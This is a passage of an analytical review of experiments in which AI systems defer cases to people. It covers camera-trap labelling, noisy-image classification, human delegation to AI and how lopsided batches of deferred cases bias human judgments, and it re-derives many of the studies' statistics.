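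When the model was wrong, people shown only its prediction were accurate 41.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with an average of 50.6% for the other three messages. When the model was right, the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points over no message. The model was wrong on half the pictures, so the loss of 8.7 points and the gain of 5.1 average out to a loss of 1.8.

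Bondi and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to how many answers a prediction could change. People and the model tend to get the same pictures wrong. With no message, people's answers agreed with the model's 69.6% of the time when it was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong. Showing a correct prediction can therefore fix only the remaining 30.4% of answers, while showing a wrong one can spoil the 55.1% that would otherwise have been right.

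The numbers fit this account remarkably well. A gain of 5.1 points out of a possible 30.4 means that about 17% of the people who could switch did so. A loss of 8.7 out of 55.1 is about 16%. The paper describes participants as taking more notice of incorrect predictions, but on this reckoning they were about equally ready to follow either kind. (The paper's separate estimates of accuracy without a prediction, 66.3% where the model is right and 50.5% where it is wrong, give 15% and 17%.)

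This suggests a simple rule for when to show a withheld prediction on a yes-or-no task. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy on deferred cases, $a$ and $b$ people's unaided accuracy where the model is right and where it is wrong, and $s$ the share of disagreeing people who switch. Showing the prediction changes human accuracy by

$$s\,\big[\,q(1-a)-(1-q)\,b\,\big].$$

The left-hand product represents people who would have been wrong and can be corrected, and the right-hand one represents people who would have been right and can be misled. The total is positive only if $q$ exceeds $b/(1-a+b)$. With $a=0.696$ and $b=0.551$, the break-even point is about 64%, while people working with no message were right only 58.4% of the time. The prediction has to be more accurate than the person by a margin because the two share so many errors.

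The real deferred pictures, at 57.7%, are also below that line, but closer to it than the experimental set. With $s$ at 16%, the formula gives a loss from showing predictions of about 1 point on the real mix and about 2 points on the 50-50 mix. The practice round may also have exaggerated the harm, because participants saw the AI get nine out of ten right and then saw predictions that were right half the time. Someone who had used the system for a month and learned how often its predictions on deferred pictures were wrong might well follow them less.

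When people saw the deferral notice along with the prediction, wrong predictions no longer pulled their accuracy below chance, presumably because they gave less weight to a guess marked as deferred. Correct predictions probably helped less too, since overall accuracy with both messages was only about 59%, roughly the same as with no message.

Where people and the model make different mistakes, the harm should disappear. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found something close to this. About 2,000 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o gave each statement a probability of being true. In two of the five arrangements tested, the system decided the statements it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Overall accuracy, including the automated decisions, was 74.9% when people saw the probability for each statement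 and 74.7% when they saw only the average for the statements sent to them. The human and AI errors were nearly unrelated, so $a$ and $b$ are about equal and the break-even point is human accuracy. People got a little over 60% of the uncertain statements right, and the model's best guesses were right 50% to 69% of the time depending on the statement, so the rule predicts roughly the near-zero effect that the experiment found.

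The camera-trap experiment therefore doesn't justify a rule of never showing the withheld prediction. A designer needs to know how often the prediction is right on deferred cases and how much people's errors overlap with the model's, and can measure both from recorded labels. Those labels can't be used to measure $s$, the share of people who switch, but if people are equally ready to follow right and wrong predictions, $s$ affects only the size of the change, not its direction.

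### Does the notice make people try harder?

There is no comparable account of why the notice helps. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took it as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder. This is plausible, but they did not analyze response times, and they recommend that later studies collect them.

Alternatively, participants may have tried less hard on the pictures *without* the notice. Half of the pictures were marked "deferred", and participants didn't know that the model had deferred all of them. They could reasonably have concluded that the model could handle the unmarked pictures, and gone through those faster. The 3.5-point gap would then reflect carelessness on the unmarked pictures.

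Which of these is true matters in practice because reviewers in a working split system receive only deferred pictures. A notice on every picture would set none apart, so the effect would vanish if it depends on contrast. It also matters for the invariance assumption. The "no message" pictures are a poor stand-in for people working without AI, because participants saw them in a session full of messages about AI. The experiment had no separate group that labeled the same pictures without any mention of AI, which would have supplied the missing baseline. It therefore shows that the message changes people's accuracy, but not whether live accuracy on deferred cases is above or below what recorded labels would predict.

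The fact-checking experiment offers some indirect evidence on effort, and it favors the less flattering explanation. Agarwal and colleagues timed their participants and recorded whether they looked anything up. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the odds at fifty-fifty. On its face, that looks like extra effort in response to uncertainty. But the researchers could also compare these times with a condition in which people saw no assessment of the individual statement:

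| The AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time when people see it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | 1.7 |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 second | 0.8 |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | 0.8 |

The fact-checkers put in less effort than usual when the AI was confident, and no more than usual when it was unsure. If the camera-trap participants behaved the same way, the gap came from the unmarked pictures. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though. The fact-checkers saw a probability instead of a deferral notice and earned a bonus for each correct answer, while the camera-trap participants earned a flat £7.

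Self-reports weakly support the same conclusion. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make financial decisions with advice from an AI. For some participants, the AI replaced its advice on two of the eight decisions with "No advice available." People who rated their own financial skills highly reported less mental burden with this system than with one that always advised (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), and everyone else reported the same burden with both systems. But the researchers chose the abstentions at random and told participants that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, so a missing answer gave little warning that the question was difficult.

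Even if good timing data showed that the notice made people slower on the Serengeti pictures, they might have been searching more carefully or just hesitating. Extra time doesn't always improve an answer. In an image-classification experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), slower answers were slightly less likely to be correct, even after allowing for how noisy the image was. A better test would vary the reason given in the notice. If "selected at random for a second look" works as well as "AI model deferred", then the notice doesn't work by leading people to infer that the picture is difficult.

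The notice may also raise accuracy without any extra effort, by making people more willing to report an animal. Most people who see nothing in a picture will say that it is blank, but those told "AI model deferred" may suspect that something is there. In an invented example, a cautious participant reports an animal in 29% of the pictures that contain one and in 12% of the blanks. Half of the pictures contain animals, so this participant is right 58.5% of the time. Suppose the notice makes the participant much less cautious but no better at spotting animals. Under the standard model of such judgments, they could report animals in 62% of the animal pictures and 38% of the blanks, and be right 62% of the time. This would account for the whole observed gain, but it requires a very large change in caution. A smaller change combined with slightly more effort could also produce the gain.

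Bondi and colleagues report accuracy for each message but not separate rates of false positives and false negatives, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. The distinction matters because extra false positives do little harm when the next step is identifying species, but could be harmful elsewhere. Designers also can't assume that people will shift toward being more careful not to miss things. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a randomized study of clinicians, found that withholding predictions increased false negatives.

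### How far the result carries, and what it is worth

Bondi and colleagues write that their specific findings, that the notice helps and the prediction hurts, are unlikely to hold across datasets, uses or levels of expertise. They also gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures. Both did better with the notice, but the four messages compared somewhat differently for each of them. With only 20 pictures per message, one picture changes a score by 5 points, so this is too little data to count as a replication.

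Other studies give reason to share their doubts. In the financial experiment, people who considered themselves skilled accepted the AI's later advice more often when it had sometimes abstained than when it had always advised (53.3% against 38.2%). The other participants saw the same pattern of abstention but accepted later advice somewhat less often (68.1% against 73.4%), though this difference was not significant by itself. These results concern advice on later decisions, not accuracy on the ones where the AI abstained, but they suggest that an average over Prolific participants could be a bad guide to how specialists react. A separate experiment on AI delegation found no benefit from telling people that an AI had chosen their cases.

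If the 3.5 points are real, they are worth very little in this particular system. At a deferral rate of 1%, the notice adds

$$0.01 \times 3.5 = 0.035$$

percentage points to team accuracy. On 109,000 pictures a month, that is about 38 more correct labels. The notice costs nothing to display, so it could still be worth having, but no one would notice the difference in the final dataset.

An extra 3.5 points of human accuracy looks much more important when compared with the gain from deferring at all. When people aren't shown the model's prediction, their accuracy is about 60%, after weighting the results to match the real deferred pictures. The model is right on 57.7% of those pictures, so people beat it by only about 2 points, and deferring adds about 0.02 points to team accuracy. The extra 3.5 points would nearly triple that gain, to about 0.055 points. These estimates assume that novices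 do the reviewing, and the project's regular volunteers may well be more accurate.

At a deferral rate of 20%, the same arithmetic gives $0.20 \times 3.5 = 0.7$ points, or about 760 more correct labels a month, if the notice has the same effect on these photographs. Its effect would almost certainly be smaller. The model made about 3,800 errors over the whole test set, and deferring 20% would send people 30,000 pictures. Even if these included every error, the model would have been right on about 87% of them. In most of them, the animal or its absence would be fairly obvious to people too, so a notice would improve their labels much less.

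The larger figure is more realistic when a model is unsure about many cases that people also find hard, as with the ARDS scans. If a notice raised or lowered physicians' accuracy on those scans by 3.5 points, the calculated gain from deferral would change by about a third.

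## Experiments in which the AI chooses the human's cases

The camera-trap system deferred pictures when the model was unsure, whether or not people were better at them. Learning to defer is meant to pass on the cases that people do well. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested such a system with live participants and told only some of them that an AI had picked their cases.

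### Pictures that suit people

The task was to classify pictures into 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and boat. The pictures were the 1,200 in ImageNet-16H, at noise level 110. The system uses one neural network to classify each picture and another, trained on one recorded label per picture, to predict whether a person would classify it correctly. It defers when it estimates that the person is more likely to be correct than its own answer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this rule is optimal when the true probabilities are used instead of estimates.

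The 196 participants came from Prolific and received $1.50 for about ten minutes of work. They were randomly assigned to one of three groups, and each practiced on three pictures before labeling 20 more. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction with the task and their self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to do it).

| Group | Pictures | What participants knew | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Self-efficacy (1–7) |
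|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | deferred | an AI had passed them on | 84.51% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Hidden | deferred | nothing about an AI | 83.73% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Control | random | nothing about an AI | 67.13% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Both groups with deferred pictures beat the control group by a statistically significant margin on all three measures. The disclosed and hidden groups didn't differ significantly on any of them.

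The control group labeled different pictures, so the 16.6-point gap between the hidden and control groups could come entirely from the system picking pictures that people find easy. The gap therefore does not show that deferral makes people better at the task, although *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, summarizes the finding as deferral improving task performance.

On the deferred pictures, the model alone would have been right 60% of the time. Hemmer and colleagues combined the disclosed group's accuracy with the model's accuracy on the pictures it kept, and got a team accuracy of 80.01%, against 75.83% for the model alone. They don't state the deferral rate, but it follows from these figures. Since the gain equals the deferral rate times the human margin,

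$$\text{deferral rate} = \frac{80.01-75.83}{84.51-60} = \frac{4.18}{24.51} \approx 17\%.$$

This fits the rest of the paper. The test set was a fifth of the 1,200 pictures, or 240, and 17% of that is about 40, enough to draw a random 20 for each participant. If the model deferred exactly 40 and would have been right on 24 of them, team accuracy would be 79.9%, which is within rounding of the reported figure.

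With the deferral rate in hand, it is possible to work out how people and the model compare on the pictures that the model kept:

| Pictures | Share | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 17% | 60% | 84% |
| Kept | 83% | about 79% | about 64% |
| All | 100% | 75.8% | 67.1% |

The 64% figure is based on the assumption that people would have done as well on the deferred pictures if these had been mixed in with the others. In this experiment, people and the model have different strengths, and the system found a set of pictures on which people are 24 points ahead. The ARDS scans that the model was unsure about, by contrast, were hard for the physicians too.

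The gain is still only about ten more correct pictures out of 240. Hemmer and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but their test compares participants with a fixed score for the model, so it doesn't account for chance in which 40 or so pictures were deferred. A new test set could easily give a gain of 2 or 6 percentage points.

The experiment also doesn't show that predicting human accuracy was necessary, because no group received pictures chosen by a plain confidence rule. In Mozannar and colleagues' replay at the same noise level, selective prediction did about as well as learning to defer. The live figure of 80.0% is close to both scores, though the models and test pictures were different.

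### Telling people about the deferral

The disclosed group did 0.8 points better than the hidden group, a negligible difference (p = 0.93). Inattention is unlikely to explain why the difference was so small, because Hemmer and colleagues excluded participants who could not say afterwards whether an AI had passed pictures on to them.

In Hemmer and colleagues' study, people did about equally well whether or not they knew, while a notice raised accuracy by about 3 points in the camera-trap experiment. The two results may not conflict. If the three groups in Hemmer and colleagues' study were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of disclosure runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, which includes both zero and the camera-trap effect. The study was big enough to detect a 17-point difference between groups of pictures, but not a 3-point difference between messages.

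If the difference is real, the designs offer several possible reasons for it.

| | Camera-trap pictures | Noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the same people with and without a notice | separate groups |
| Possible answers | a scale from "no animal" to "animal" | 16 kinds of object |
| Reason for deferring | model unsure | person expected to beat the model |
| Accuracy without a notice | 58.4% | 83.7% |
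| Cases shown as not deferred | half, though the model had deferred them all | 5, which the AI had already labeled |

The comparison in the top row seems the most important to me as an explanation because it would undo the camera-trap effect altogether.

Hemmer and colleagues' hidden group had no marked pictures to compare with and no reason to think that an AI was handling anything. There was no such gap in this design, as we would expect if the camera-trap gap came from carelessness on unmarked pictures.

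The effect of a notice also depends on the possible answers. On a yes-or-no task, a notice can raise accuracy just by making people more willing to report an animal. When people choose among 16 kinds of object, no such general shift is possible, so a notice can help only if it makes them look harder. That may not help much with a noisy picture in which the bear is either visible or not.

The disclosed group may also have learned little from being told that the AI had deferred. They labeled 20 pictures and saw five that the AI had already labeled, so the AI would have seemed to defer on four pictures in five, while the real system deferred on about one in six. Deferrals that seem so frequent are a poor sign that a picture is special, and the message gave no reason for them.

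Giving people more information might have worked better. In *Task Delegation from AI to Humans*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared three groups of people who received tasks from an AI. Telling people how the AI functions raised their accuracy, and telling them about its advantages led them to complete more tasks. Hemmer and colleagues suggest testing messages that explain why the AI deferred.

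### Did confidence improve performance?

Hemmer and colleagues call self-efficacy "the underlying mechanism" of the better performance. They adapted the idea from research on managers, which finds that employees see more meaning in their work and feel more responsible for its results when a supervisor delegates to them. Other research links self-efficacy to better work, but they knew of no study showing that delegation raises it. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which uses a pair of regressions to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The disclosed group got 3.44 more pictures right out of 20 than the control group, after adjusting for variables such as age and attitude to algorithms. When self-efficacy was added to the regression, the difference fell to 2.97.

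Even if the regressions are taken at face value, self-efficacy accounts for only 0.47 of a picture, or about 14% of the effect. The true contribution may be smaller, because participants rated their confidence after labeling all 20 pictures. Nobody told them their scores, but a person who has just recognized 17 of 20 objects will usually feel more capable than one who has struggled to recognize them. Easier pictures would therefore raise both accuracy and confidence, and the regressions would give much the same results even if confidence had no effect on accuracy.

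The hidden group also weakens the comparison with managers, because its members felt as capable as the disclosed group (5.37 against 5.29) without knowing that anyone or anything had entrusted them with a task. Hemmer and colleagues accept that the change in the task, rather than knowledge of the deferral, produced the benefits.

The data for a better test probably exist. The control group's pictures came from the whole test set, so each member should have seen three or four of the deferred ones, for a total of around 220 answers. If the control group got about 84% of those right, the whole effect comes from the choice of pictures and none of it from confidence. If they got only 80% right, working through a batch of suitable pictures does seem to help. The recorded labels in ImageNet-16H allow the same check, which would directly test the invariance assumption. Hemmer and colleagues report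 neither comparison.

The satisfaction result has a similar weakness. The groups differ by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and self-efficacy accounts for nearly all of that difference in the regressions. But one of the three satisfaction questions asks how satisfied people are with their own performance, which is close to asking about self-efficacy. The finding that people didn't mind having an AI choose their work for ten minutes is still useful.

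Westphal, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding AI Delegation*, extend the analysis and find that deferral can protect people with low visual processing ability from performing poorly and enjoying the task less. Their study also has 196 participants and appears to be the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### When people choose what to hand over

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared letting the AI choose which cases to hand to a person with the reverse, in which a person looks at each case and may hand it to the AI. They found that teams beat the AI alone when the AI handed over cases, but not when people did. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a revised version of a working paper that they submitted in 2019, describes the experiments in detail.

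Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten options for each. The AI was an image classifier that got 77 of the 100 right. In the main experiment, 149 people worked alone, and another 154 could delegate photographs to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was, and they earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. In the reverse arrangement, the AI delegated a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

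| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that defers to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation of every photograph | 89.9% |

The 2.4-point gain from letting people delegate is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Letting the AI defer to people produced a 10-point gain over the AI alone, and only three of the 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

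Perfect allocation beats the AI alone by 12.9 points, so only the person was right on about 13% of the photographs. It beats people alone by 18.2 points, so only the AI was right on about 18%. People therefore had more to gain from delegating than the AI did, but they captured about an eighth of their possible gain, while the AI captured more than three-quarters of its own. Someone who delegated every photograph without looking would have scored 77%, three points above the average for people who chose which ones to delegate.

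The 87% was calculated after the experiment, during which no AI deferred any cases. The 146 people in that condition classified all 100 photographs, in a setup identical to working alone, and the researchers then worked out which of their answers would have counted. They did this on purpose, so that differences in how people classify photographs wouldn't affect the comparison. But the 87% therefore relies on the invariance assumption, whereas the 74.0% comes from people who were actually delegating.

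I would not throw the result out for this.

The gap is 13 points, so a reaction to deferral would have to be very large to reverse the ranking. Hemmer and colleagues' participants actually received deferred pictures, and knowing this did not make them less accurate. The exact size of the AI's 10-point gain is less certain.

The AI's rule is also plain selective prediction. It uses one number for people's accuracy on every photograph and ignores which ones they find easy. That was enough here because the AI's confidence was close to its accuracy. Its confidence averaged 76.9%, and it got 77% of the photographs right. In a later experiment with blurrier versions of the photographs, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's to 48%, but the best confidence threshold still gave about 63% accuracy (again by replay).

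### Why people delegate badly

People might delegate badly because they dislike relying on an AI, don't know a sensible rule for when to delegate, or can't tell which cases they will get wrong. Fügener and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with another 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. For the third group, the software delegated those photographs automatically.

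| Group | Share delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who heard the rule delegated more than twice as often, so most of them had no strong objection to using the AI. But accuracy rose only to about the AI's own level. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know. On the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people could classify, participants were less certain about the harder ones and delegated them more often. On the other 41, neither certainty nor delegation was clearly related to difficulty.

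One plausible reason is that a very hard photograph often doesn't look hard. Someone may mistake one breed of dog for another without feeling any doubt, whereas they at least know they could be wrong when a photograph looks confusing.

People's certainty was still a good guide to whether they were right. In the free-choice group, the answers people kept for themselves were right 43% of the time at the lowest certainty rating, then 52%, 68% and 87% at the highest. But certainty wasn't enough to identify the 18% of photographs on which the AI would be right and they would be wrong, because a photograph that makes a person uncertain may also be too hard for the AI.

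Reluctance may also play a larger part than the paper allows. When the rule was enforced, people reported high certainty more readily, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that some did so to stop the software from taking photographs away from them. In another experiment, 141 people saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of photographs, against 12.0% for people without feedback, and were right about 54% of the time. Half of them delegated no more than one photograph in 100. A person doesn't need fine judgment about individual photographs to notice that they are wrong nearly half the time and the AI is wrong less than a quarter of the time. (Fügener and colleagues ran this experiment during the pandemic and blame the low scores on careless participants, who may not have read the feedback.)

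### Later experiments on delegating to an AI

*Knowing (Not) to Know* provides better evidence for the metaknowledge explanation, because its experiment changed people's confidence. In it, 149 German real estate agents estimated the listing prices of four apartments and could delegate any of them to an AI. Half of the agents first saw charts of how the AI weighs features such as living space. These agents overestimated their own accuracy by 29 percentage points, compared with 43 points for the others, and about three-quarters of the difference came from lower confidence. They also delegated 54% of the apartments instead of 41%, and their average error over all apartments was about €184,000 instead of €335,000.

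The improvement seems to come from better choices about what to hand over, because the agents hadn't become better at pricing apartments. When they had to decide whether to delegate before seeing an apartment's details, the charts made no difference to the accuracy of the estimates they kept. But the AI alone had an average error of about €114,000, so the agents were still making the results worse by keeping cases.

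A second experiment, run in April 2025, found the same pattern when finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The charts cut overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2 and raised accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. They also lowered confidence from 69.8% to 66.2% on loans that people usually judge well, although people get about 80% of those right. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that such underconfidence may lead people to delegate too much and waste their own expertise.

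The most encouraging results for human delegators come from a trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Its 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI teammates that could buzz in and answer without asking. A team that answered wrong lost points and could not answer that question again. Before each question, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every question would turn out.

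These players had real stakes and saw their AI teammates succeed and fail in public. They also faced an easier decision than the Mechanical Turk workers did. A team deciding whether to mute an AI only has to judge how good it is overall, which it can do after a few obviously bad answers, whereas a person deciding whether to delegate a photograph has to judge whether they are about to get that particular one wrong. Still, 73% of the players' muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had already lost them points.

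## Experiments on how many cases, and which kinds, are deferred

Deferral also determines how many cases a person gets and how often each answer is correct among those cases. Replays leave out both factors. One live experiment varied how often the AI deferred, and another varied the mix of cases it deferred.

### Deferring more often

Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, studied security screening, where legal and ethical concerns rule out full automation and the software has to pass some cases to a person. Participants matched faces alongside an automated face verification system, and the researchers varied its deferral rate. At higher rates, people were better at telling matching faces from non-matching ones (higher sensitivity), but they also had a higher workload, got through fewer cases and trusted the AI less.

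The lower throughput is expected because people are slower than software. The deferral loss has no term for the drop in trust. Users may take extra deferrals as a sign that the AI can't handle the task, even if it has become more accurate on the cases it keeps.

The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. People may have improved with practice, or looked more carefully because they trusted the AI less. But in a working system, a higher deferral rate also sends people cases that the model is less uncertain about, which are usually easier for people too. Average sensitivity would then rise even if nobody looked more carefully. Comparing people's answers to the same pairs of faces at different deferral rates would show how much of the gain remains when the cases are the same. If people do better on the same faces at higher deferral rates, a replay will underestimate the benefit of deferring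 more.

The deferral rate can also change how many of the faces are mismatches. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals and fake IDs, found that when people get feedback on their answers, an uneven mix of matches and mismatches changes how readily they report a mismatch.

### Rare classes among the deferred cases

Pesenti and colleagues studied the mix directly, starting with the software. They compared selective prediction, the loss that Mozannar and colleagues introduced in 2023, and Compare Confidence, a method that trains a second model to predict human errors and weighs its output against the classifier's confidence. One task was to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, which made up only 3.21% of the training scans. At 90% coverage, a rule that ignored the diagnosis would defer about 10% of the collapsed lungs. All three methods deferred far more:

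| Method | Collapsed lungs deferred | Collapsed lungs as a share of deferred scans |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues' loss | 38.1% | about 12% |
| Selective prediction | 48.3% | about 16% |
| Compare Confidence | 46% | about 15% |

The estimates in the right-hand column assume that collapsed lungs were as common in the test scans as in the training scans. On that assumption, a scan with a collapsed lung was four to five and a half times as likely to be deferred as one without. The likely reason is that a model trained on few examples of a condition rarely predicts it with high confidence.

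The rare class remains a minority of the cases people see even when a model defers it disproportionately. Without a model, a radiologist would find a collapsed lung in about one scan in 31. Among the deferred scans, the rate would be one in six to eight. Deferral therefore makes the mix more even here, which should reduce any harm from uneven mixes.

Deferrals were much more lopsided when Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class from each of three other datasets and retrained the models, again at 90% coverage. As the class became rarer in training, its share of the deferred galaxy pictures rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% under Compare Confidence. Its share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to 90% or more under all three methods. In CIFAR-10H, which has ten classes, the share rose from 6% or 7% to around 30%.

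These results apply to a class that is rare in training but fairly common in use. If a system defers 10% of all cases, a class can make up 90% of the deferred cases only if it makes up at least 9% of incoming cases. This could happen with a diagnostic model trained before an outbreak, but not with a model for a disease that stays rare, at least at this deferral rate.

### Galaxies in lopsided batches

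For the user study, Pesenti and colleagues asked people to classify pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Smooth galaxies fade gradually from the center, while non-smooth ones have visible features such as spiral arms. The pictures came from those deferred by Mozannar and colleagues' method. Pesenti's team removed poor or unusual images and those on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators agreed, leaving 135 of each class. The resulting set is cleaner than what a real system would defer to people.

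Each participant judged 150 pictures in random order. One group saw 75 smooth and 75 non-smooth, another saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, and a third saw the reverse. The pictures for all three groups came from the same two pools. Participants received no feedback, and the top scorers earned a bonus. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific and excluded the 74 who had left the browser tab more than once. Excluding them made little difference to the results.

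Every group read the same explanation that an AI model had "decided it was safer/better to involve a human decision maker" for these 150 images. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the mix of cases. It doesn't measure how people respond to abstention itself, because no group judged the same images without being told about an AI.

| Group | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Raw overall accuracy |
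|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (50/50) | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| Mostly smooth (90/10) | 62% | about 86% | 65% |
| Mostly non-smooth (10/90) | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(Two of the approximate figures follow from the overall accuracies, and all three fit the odds ratios in the paper.) People did worst on whichever class they saw most often. Within each class, every difference between groups was statistically significant except the one between 72% and 79%.

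In the paper's main statistical model, group had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.735), even though the raw scores differ by about 10 points. The model includes the class of each galaxy, so its main effect compares the groups as if everyone had seen equal numbers of both classes. With equal weights, the averages are about 75%, 74% and 72%, because each lopsided group gained on its rare class roughly what it lost on its common one. Raw accuracy weights the classes by how often they appeared, so nine-tenths of a lopsided group's score came from the class it judged badly. The model captures these losses in the interaction between group and class, which was highly significant (p < 0.001). When Pesenti and colleagues fitted another model without the class, to look for fatigue, the difference between groups was significant (p = 0.007).

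Raw accuracy counts toward team accuracy, but comparing it across groups isn't quite fair, since smooth galaxies were somewhat harder and the groups saw different numbers of them. If people in the lopsided groups had judged each class as well as the balanced group did, they would have scored about 73% with mostly smooth galaxies and 77% with mostly non-smooth ones. They actually scored 65% and 66%. The change in behavior therefore lowered their accuracy by about 8 and 11 points, which would lower team accuracy by roughly a point at a deferral rate of 10%. This directly violates the invariance assumption, because people judged the same pictures differently depending on the other pictures in the batch, even though everyone had the same notice and screen.

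A participant who gave the majority answer all 150 times would have scored 90%, about 25 points above the average participant. But nobody had told participants about the mix, and their answers hardly reflected it. Calculated from the accuracies above, the share of galaxies that people called smooth was 47% in the balanced group, 57% when nine in ten were smooth, and 40% when only one in ten was.

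Their ability to tell the classes apart changed much less. Signal detection theory splits performance into this ability, called sensitivity, and a criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before giving a particular answer. The standard formula, applied to the group averages, gives a sensitivity of about 1.4 for the balanced and mostly smooth groups and 1.2 for the mostly non-smooth group, where 0 is guessing. The main change was in the criterion, as people demanded more evidence before giving the answer that was usually right.

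### Rare targets or long runs?

Pesenti and colleagues considered two ways a lopsided mix could affect people. One is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets when they are rare. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives, and missed a much larger share of them when the proportion of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted toward "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target is present. That average is probably somewhat too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

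The test-taker's effect is named after students who have answered "C" four times in a row and talk themselves out of a fifth because they expect the correct answers to look evenly mixed. In a randomly ordered batch that is 90% smooth, runs of smooth galaxies average about ten pictures. The galaxy participants had also seen six examples of each class beforehand, which could easily suggest an even split.

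Under the prevalence effect, people should do worst on the rare class, like the airport screener in the paper's example who lets a dangerous object through. If the test-taker's effect holds instead, they should give the rare answer too often and do worst on the common class. Participants did worst on the common class, whichever class that was, which clearly favors the test-taker's effect.

Pesenti and colleagues then tested more specifically whether people were reacting to runs of identical answers. They looked at every trial on which a participant switched from one answer to the other. In both lopsided groups, but not in the balanced one, a switch was less likely to be correct after a longer run. They call this analysis exploratory because it followed up on a pattern they had already found, and they don't treat it as conclusive.

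They are right to be cautious, because the same result would appear if people paid no attention to runs. Participants in the mostly smooth group who judged each picture independently, with the accuracies in the table, would say "smooth" 57% of the time. Their longest runs would therefore be mostly runs of "smooth", and a switch out of one would be to "non-smooth". That answer would be right only about 20% of the time, because few pictures in this group are non-smooth. A switch in the other direction would be right about 98% of the time, but it would usually follow a shorter run. Overall, these participants would be correct on 64% of switches after a single answer and on 43% after a run of five. In the balanced group, both kinds of switch would be right about 75% of the time, so run length wouldn't matter. A better analysis would compare only switches in the same direction.

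Concept change is another possible explanation. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots between purple and blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue. They also started calling neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare. Similarly, a person who sees few non-smooth galaxies would start to count slightly uneven ones as non-smooth, which predicts the same errors as the test-taker's effect.

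Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the opposite effects of rarity in earlier research to whether people received feedback. People judged dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. When they were told after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer of the dots blue, as in the prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more of them blue. The proposed explanation is that people with feedback notice that most of their errors are false positives and become stricter, while people without it notice only that they keep giving the same answer, suspect that their standards have slipped, and compensate.

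That second mechanism is close to the test-taker's effect, and it fits the galaxy study, which gave no feedback. Withholding feedback is also realistic, because when a working system defers a case, there is usually no correct answer available to check the person's response against right away.

Results from lay participants may not apply to specialists, however. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, gave medical practitioners batches of X-rays in which either 80% or 20% showed a fracture, without feedback. Practitioners whose specialty didn't involve hip fractures missed 27.9% of the fractures when these were common and 24.6% when they were rare, a change in the same direction as the galaxy participants'. Radiologists, orthopedists and emergency physicians instead missed fewer when fractures were common (19.7%) than when they were rare (23.6%). The shifts in criterion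 differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.04), but neither shift was significant alone, so this evidence is only suggestive.

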